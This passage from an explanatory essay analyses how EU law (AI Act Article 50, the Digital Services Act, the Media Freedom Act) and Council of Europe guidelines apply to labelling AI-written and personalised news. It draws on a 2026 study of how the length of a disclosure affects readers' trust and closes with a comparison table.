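The length of an AI disclosure can affect readers' trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read AI-assisted news with no disclosure, one line, or a detailed statement, using wording adapted from outlets such as Britain's Mirror and the Danish broadcaster DR. The detailed statements lowered trust and willingness to subscribe, even though they assured readers that a human had reviewed the text. The single line didn't, though with so few participants the study could easily have missed a small effect.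 About two-thirds of participants still preferred the detailed version.

The experiment also gives some reason to hope that readers would use the reference version. After each article, participants could spend a token to reveal its source, and they did so most often when the disclosure was detailed and least often when there was none. In interviews, though, they said their main reason for checking was interest in the topic. Most of those who preferred a one-line disclosure wanted more detail on demand, which a short label that opens the reference version would provide.

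A publisher that discloses alone loses trust to rivals that keep quiet, which is an argument for making everyone disclose.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, does this in part. Providers, who supply an AI system under their own name, must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, and must put machine-readable marks on AI-written text. Deployers, who use an AI system professionally, must visibly label AI-written or AI-altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

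An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left these duties in place. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) describes one exception, for generative systems on the market before August. Their providers had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks.

A publisher doesn't need the visible label if somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a human has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the review must include fact-checking, so a quick grammar check isn't enough. The exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the editor signs off.

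Most tailored news fails that last condition. If software rewrites an article after an editor approves it, her approval no longer covers the result. She could approve each version instead, but an app with 112 stories a day in eight versions has up to 896 texts, which would take about 75 hours to check at five minutes each. Newsrooms can realistically do this only for a few versions of a few stories. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* notes that media companies signing the voluntary code may rely on their existing editorial procedures. This spares them new paperwork, but editors would still have to read each version.

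Text from chatbots mostly doesn't need the visible label. The European Commission counts a text as published only if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can access it, which excludes a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user. The user must still know that she is talking to an AI, and the text must still carry a machine-readable mark. An unrequested version that a newspaper's app writes for a single subscriber is harder to classify, because the newspaper offers the service to everybody but only one person can see each text. If the Commission's reasoning about chatbots applies, a newspaper would have to label one slanted version written for 10,000 readers but not 10,000 individually slanted versions. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

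A platform that only passes on other people's text has no duty under Article 50, though the Commission encourages it to preserve marks and labels. A platform whose own AI writes the summary must mark it. The marks show only that AI wrote or altered the text. Providers don't have to record what the original was or how it changed, and the Commission exempts translations and light editing from marking.

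### Rules on platforms and choice

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main criteria they use to rank content, and the largest must offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling. These rules cover which stories Anna sees but not how they are worded. The largest platforms must also assess risks to civic discourse, including risks from AI-altered content, and a regulator could use that duty to ask about tailored rewriting.

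The European Media Freedom Act includes a right to customize the media offering, which applies from 8 May 2027 according to EU Reporter's *Europe strengthens media freedom, independence and pluralism* (2025). The wording published by informitv covers the settings of devices and interfaces that control access to services "providing programmes", so viewers will be able to rearrange a television's menu but not control the text of an article. The Act also requires very large platforms to give media companies 24 hours to reply before removing their content, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA)* (2026). This rule covers removal, so a platform that rewrites an article instead needn't give notice.

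The Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the Responsible Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Journalism* (2024) fit this problem best, though the Council has no power to enforce them here. They ask for "accountable personalisation" of content as well as recommendations. They say readers should be able to see and adjust their profiles, choose between settings or opt out, and get regular reminders that a service is personalized, with instructions for undoing it. News organizations should disclose AI use whenever it might meaningfully affect how people interpret the result. That would cover a slanted version an editor had approved, which the AI Act exempts from disclosure. Platforms should avoid interfering with news content or overwriting editorial standards, which is close to what the BBC wanted from Apple.

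| Rule | Publisher's rewrite | Platform's rewrite | Chatbot's private answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, visible label | Yes, unless a human reviewed the final text; unclear if only one person can see it | Yes, if the platform publishes its own AI text; probably not for summaries on one person's phone | No |
| AI Act, machine-readable mark | Yes, but the duty falls on the AI system's provider | Yes, on the same terms | Yes |
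| Digital Services Act, recommender rules | No | Ranking only | No, unless regulators class the service as a platform or search engine, and then ranking only |
| Media Freedom Act, right to customize | No | No | No |
| Council of Europe guidelines, not binding | Yes | Yes | Arguably, if the chatbot counts as a platform that passes on news |
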